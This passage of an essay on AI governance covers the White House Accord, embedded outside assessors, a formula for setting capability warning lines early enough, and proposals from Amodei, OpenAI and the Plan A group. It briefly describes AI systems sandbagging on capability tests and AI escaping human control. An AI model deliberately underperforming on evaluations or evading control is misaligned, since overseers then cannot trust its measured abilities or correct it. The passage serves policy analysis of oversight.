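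On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police" in a headline.

The accord has had some practical effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

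Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The assessors can make it harder for OpenAI to hide a problem, but they cannot order the company to stop.

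Some rules for AI developers are binding. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several AI laws, including those of California and the European Union. Regulators can compare a company's conduct with such a document, but the company writes the procedures itself.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar renewed his call for the ban on the day Amodei published his latest proposals. A ban would be a much firmer line than any company's, but the bill has not become law.

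### How early must a line be drawn?

A line is useful only if the watcher still has time to act after the builder crosses it. Suppose capacity doubles every *d* months, and the watcher needs *L* months after the crossing to decide and carry out its response. By then capacity will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). If *K* is the level of capacity at the point of no return, the line must be no higher than

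*K* × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

If a decision takes 12 months, the warning line must be set at one half of *K* when capacity doubles every year, and at one eighth when it doubles every four months. The middle column in the table below uses seven months, Epoch AI's doubling time for the computing capacity of the largest single site.

| Time needed to act | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months |
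|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% of *K* | 91% | 84% |
| 6 months | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 12 months | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 24 months | 25% | 9% | 2% |

A developer that can stop within a month could set its warning line fairly close to the dangerous level. A government that needs two years to pass a law would have to set its line at a small fraction of that level, where the AI systems might still look harmless.

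If faster progress halves the doubling time, the fraction has to be squared, so a line at one half moves to one quarter and a line at one eighth moves to one sixty-fourth. If a company doubles its pace of development, as METR thinks Anthropic has, a line it set earlier can come too late.

Tests can miss some of a model's capability, so the line has to be lower still. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may get more out of the same model. If tests find only half of what a model can do, a line at one eighth has to move to one sixteenth. The 2023 rules also called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. If capability grew in step with computing power, a model just below the line at one test could be almost twice as capable by the next, so the line would have to be halved again.

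The formula also assumes that someone knows *K*, but nobody knows it for an AI that might escape human control. With a doubling time of four months, overestimating *K* by a factor of eight is as bad as losing a year. Research on which abilities would make an AI unstoppable could therefore help as much as faster government action.

### How do lines fail, and what could fix them?

Developers can make their systems more capable without crossing a warning line. In a proposal published within hours of Amodei's latest essay, OpenAI suggested basing shared capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay within the limit while using those techniques to build a much more capable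 system, just as North Korea turned to centrifuges while its plutonium program was frozen. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which should help.

An AI system could also stay below a warning line by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. The second option is safer, but it will sometimes restrict a model that was not sandbagging.

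Developers also change their warning lines. OpenAI has sometimes made its rules stricter, and changing a threshold makes sense when new evidence shows it is wrong. But a developer has a strong reason to loosen a line when its own model is approaching it. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would have counted as critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm, and said it would address persuasion through other policies. The removed line would have been relevant if an AI gained power by advising officials, as in *AI 2027*.

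The clause about rivals' models makes it easier for OpenAI to move its lines in future. If another developer releases a dangerous system with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. This is reasonable for one company, since its restraint achieves less once a similar system is available. But if every company adopted the clause, the least careful one could lead the rest to weaken their protections. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its September announcement about Astra.

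Amodei wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds, according to Diario TI, though he proposes no values for them. An agency would have less to gain from a particular model's release than its developer would, but it would still depend on developers for much of its information.

The earlier a warning line is set, the more false alarms it causes. A line at one eighth of the dangerous level will catch many systems that would never have become dangerous, and a government that shut down each of them would soon lose public support. Setting several lines, with a stronger response at each, would reduce this problem. A low line could require outside tests and better security, a higher one could restrict access, and only the highest would stop development. OpenAI's high and critical levels partly work this way, and its response on 7 August, when it knew only that Astra might be critical, was proportionate.

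OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is useful because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas in most of the historical cases uncertainty led to a request for more evidence. A government could apply the same rule over months instead of minutes by requiring a developer to pause at a threshold unless it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

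The biggest weakness is that nobody outside the companies can enforce their warning lines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". So far, holding a model back has been voluntary. Amodei proposes a law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

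He also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt. The wait would lengthen *d* in the formula. Suppose each new generation doubles capacity and takes four months to build. A three-month wait would stretch the cycle to seven months, and the warning line for a decision that takes 12 months could rise from 13 to 30 per cent of *K*. The real gain would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models during the wait.

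Critics think the proposals do too little. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts expect them to miss the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable while Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

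OpenAI's own proposal leaves open how it would be enforced. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A rival asked to stop at the same level would have to trust those figures.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a plan that does not depend on that trust. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write both scenarios, describes it as a wish list, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side could inspect.

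Both countries would then cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. For roughly ten years, those systems would work in closely guarded data centres on making more powerful AI safe. The planners put the main pause below superintelligence because they think people could still contain expert-level systems even if some were misaligned.

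This addresses several of the weaknesses. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so inspectors could count them, and a company that stopped at the ceiling would not lose its place to a rival. The planners estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, some cheating would be tolerable. But the estimate depends on how quickly algorithms improve, since better ones would let a secret project do more with the same chips.

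China's agreement to Plan A is more plausible than it may sound, because China is behind in AI and would gain from enforced parity with the United States. The failed Spratly freeze would have required the most from China, but under Plan A the United States, which proposes the deal, would give up more.

That leaves the problem with the US government. The scenario simply assumes that American leaders make good decisions, including giving up a lead in a technology they consider vital. The planners also expect several frightening advances in AI to convince the government first, so the plan depends on a warning that is alarming enough to prompt action but early enough to be useful.

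The equipment for monitoring the data centres does not exist yet, and the planners think it would take one to two years to get ready. If work on it began only after a line was crossed, and capacity doubled every four months, the line would have to be set at about 4 per cent of *K* to allow for an 18-month wait. Governments could shorten the wait by paying for the equipment now, before they agree on anything else.
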